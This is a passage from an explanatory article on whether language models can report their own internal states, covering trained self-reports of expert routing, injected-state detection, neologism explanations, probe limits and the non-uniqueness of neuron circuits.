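The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on thousands of labelled sentences, while the average log-probability is a single number that wasn't trained for the task. A decoder trained on many output probabilities might do better, just as extra logits revealed the colours of objects in images when the odds of "yes" against "no" did not. The researchers also didn't intervene on the hidden states, so we don't know whether the models use this information to generate text.

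### Asking a model about itself

The easiest way to infer something about a model from its outputs is to ask it. Researchers with access to the internals can then check the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2025 study by Song and colleagues in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. This is evidence against models having special access to their own states. However, the results on grammar suggest that a model could accurately report what its hidden states represent about a sentence's grammar and still disagree with its own probabilities.

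Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by asking models about facts that researchers can look up exactly. Many language models have layers with small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Geiping trained models to answer questions such as which expert the router in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". This choice never appears in the text, but researchers can easily read it from the internals.

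Training changes a model's weights, which can change the correct answers. Geiping therefore read the answers from the model's current state at every training step. The table shows results for LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a model with 32 experts per layer. For comparison, a lookup table answered each question with the answer that was most common in training for the same question and token.

| Question about a token | Guessing | Lookup table | Trained model |
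|---|---|---|---|
| Which expert ranked highest? | 3.1% | 19.0% | 62.8% |
| Which expert had a given lower rank? | 3.1% | 8.6% | 26.5% |
| Which next token had a given rank? | under 0.01% | 9.1% | 38.2% |
| Which next token was most likely, apart from the one that followed? | under 0.01% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| How much of the routing weight did the top expert get? | 1.0% | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| From which layer on did the top prediction stay the same? | 4.2% | 40.2% | 42.1% |

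The model learned to report some facts about its internals fairly well and others hardly at all. The trained model correctly answered 44.7% of the questions about the top expert that the lookup table got wrong, so it had learned more than which expert usually goes with which word.

A report based on the router's choice should change when the choice changes, even if the text stays the same. Geiping tested this with near-ties, in which tiny rounding differences decide which of two experts ranks first. The model usually named one of the two, but was no better than chance at identifying which had ranked first. Geiping also forced the router to make different choices, and reports remained better than chance in most versions of this test, but not when a random expert replaced the top one. The model may therefore have been reporting information that predicts the router's choice rather than the choice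 itself.

### Trained reports and ordinary models

The models in Geiping's study had never been given such questions before this training. Their success shows that a model can learn to report some of its internal states, but it doesn't make the statements that models without this training make about themselves more credible.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) compares a language model's reports of an internal state with and without training. Researchers injected a "pain" state into the model's hidden states. The state changed the model's behaviour, and a decoder could still read it at the point where the model's answer formed. With training, the model learned to name the state without error, but untrained it reported the state no more often than in control conditions, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. An observer relying on the untrained model's self-reports would have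 missed a state that affected its behaviour.

Training can also teach a model to give correct reports for the wrong reason. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found that ordinary training on self-reports led to what they call causal bypass, where a model's report relies on something correlated with the internal state and would not change if only that state changed. Reports became more accurate, especially on unfamiliar data, when they altered the internal values during training and taught the model to report the altered values.

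### Explaining a new word

Researchers can test a model's explanation of a concept by checking whether the explanation has the same effect as the concept. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3, a Google model with four billion parameters, and trained only the vector for that word. For example, if the training data paired requests for a "~concept answer" with single-sentence answers, the vector would come to represent single-sentence answers.

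They next asked the model for synonyms or a description of the new word. To test these, they put each one into a prompt in place of the word and measured how far it moved the model's answers from their usual style towards the training examples:

share of the gap closed = (new score − usual score) / (training score − usual score)

The table gives this share for four of the seven concepts, and the average for all seven.

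| Concept | New word | Model's description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

Most of the model's explanations of these words were surprisingly good, given that it had never seen a description of them. But it couldn't explain the new word for using "like" very well, even though the word worked perfectly. A poor explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept.

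Some explanations worked even though people would not have understood them. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the new word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also shortened replies from another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median fell from 37 sentences to 4. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about this work, notes that Gemma's "lack" answers had a terse tone that was missing when it was explicitly asked for a single sentence. The synonym may have captured part of what the new word had come to mean.

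This test compared only outputs, so another explanation might pass it equally well. It also used vectors the researchers created, so it doesn't show how well models can explain the concepts they already have.

### Reporting a change to the hidden states

Some experiments test whether models can notice changes to their hidden states without being trained to. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) recounts that Jack Lindsey injected a vector for a concept into a large model's hidden states and asked it whether anything was unusual. The model sometimes reported a change and occasionally named the concept. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. But other researchers found that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their hidden states from a change to their input, so models may be detecting that something is odd without identifying its source.

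*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) follows Lindsey in setting four conditions for an introspective report. The report must be accurate, and changing the model's internal state must change the report. The model must not have inferred that state from its own earlier outputs. The fourth condition, which is the hardest to test, is that the report must come from a representation of the state rather than a direct translation of the state into words.

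Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found very accurate reports in a model with no special training. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine short, numbered sentences and changed the hidden states for one of them:

h ← h + α · r · v

Here v is a direction of length one, r is the typical length of a hidden state in that layer, and α sets the strength of the change. With α at 4, the added vector was four times as long as a typical hidden state. The model then had to identify which sentence had been altered, and it was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The text contained no clue, so the answers must have depended on the change to the hidden states.

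The researchers had chosen the layer and strength that gave the best answers. When they made the change a few layers later, accuracy fell to 37.7%. A linear probe could also identify the altered sentence 99.1% of the time, so a model could answer correctly by using an obvious trace of the change, without any general ability to report what it is computing.

The probe was also accurate long before the model could answer correctly. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, an early stage for this model, the probe scored 98.3% while the model's answers were no better than guessing. An observer relying on the answers would have wrongly concluded that the hidden states didn't encode the location.

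### Limits of the inside view

Information can be present in a model's hidden states without the model using it. Rubin and colleagues could identify the altered sentence 37.2% of the time from the hidden states of the same model before training, when its weights were random. In other random networks, a probe still performed above chance 256 tokens after the end of the list. These untrained networks can't have learned to use the information. Their architecture carries traces of earlier tokens forward, and a probe can learn to read them.

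Interventions are better evidence of use, but they can also mislead. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) had Qwen3-0.6B choose between two possible capitals for a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer, measured as the difference between the two logits, by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model needed this constant signal, but there was no evidence that it carried information about any particular capital. The zeroing test alone had made the neurons seem to carry knowledge about capitals.

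In another experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. A model has to identify the main character, Simba, and then the killer, Scar. Yavuz took the values of 12 neurons from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and copied them into the two-step question. The models then usually ranked "Simba" above "Scar". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons to see which were enough to change the answer.

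| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which 12 selected neurons changed the preferred answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions on which 12 random neurons did | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Fewest neurons needed for the *Lion King* question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Changed answers for which two separate subsets were each enough | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

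The 30 recurrent networks that computed odd or even spread the same information over different numbers of units. Yavuz's results show that even within one network, a researcher could find two non-overlapping groups of neurons and present either as the explanation of an answer.

Two separate groups of neurons may still be parts of one mechanism, because the neurons' effects in these experiments were close to additive. Suppose the logit for "Scar" is 4 points above the logit for "Simba" and each of the 12 neurons reduces the gap by 1 point. Any five neurons would then change the answer, so there would be many pairs of separate groups, even though all 12 neurons contribute to the same sum. If the gap were 7 points, eight neurons would be needed, and any two groups of eight would overlap. This would explain why Yavuz found separate groups for 13 of the 15 answers with a gap below 4 points, but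 for only 4 of the 13 with a larger gap.

Other studies that Yavuz cites provide stronger evidence that explanations aren't unique. Méloux and colleagues listed every candidate explanation for small networks trained on toy tasks. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Chen and colleagues found circuits with different structures that each reproduced a large language model's behaviour on the same task.

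A circuit that reproduces an answer may therefore be one of several adequate descriptions. Better controls can still rule out some of them. Yavuz recommends replacing neurons' values with those from other questions and testing random neurons. Yavuz also recommends reporting how many neurons are enough to change the answer and how strongly the model preferred its original answer. In the two-step questions, values from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect came from disrupting the computation and was unrelated to Simba.
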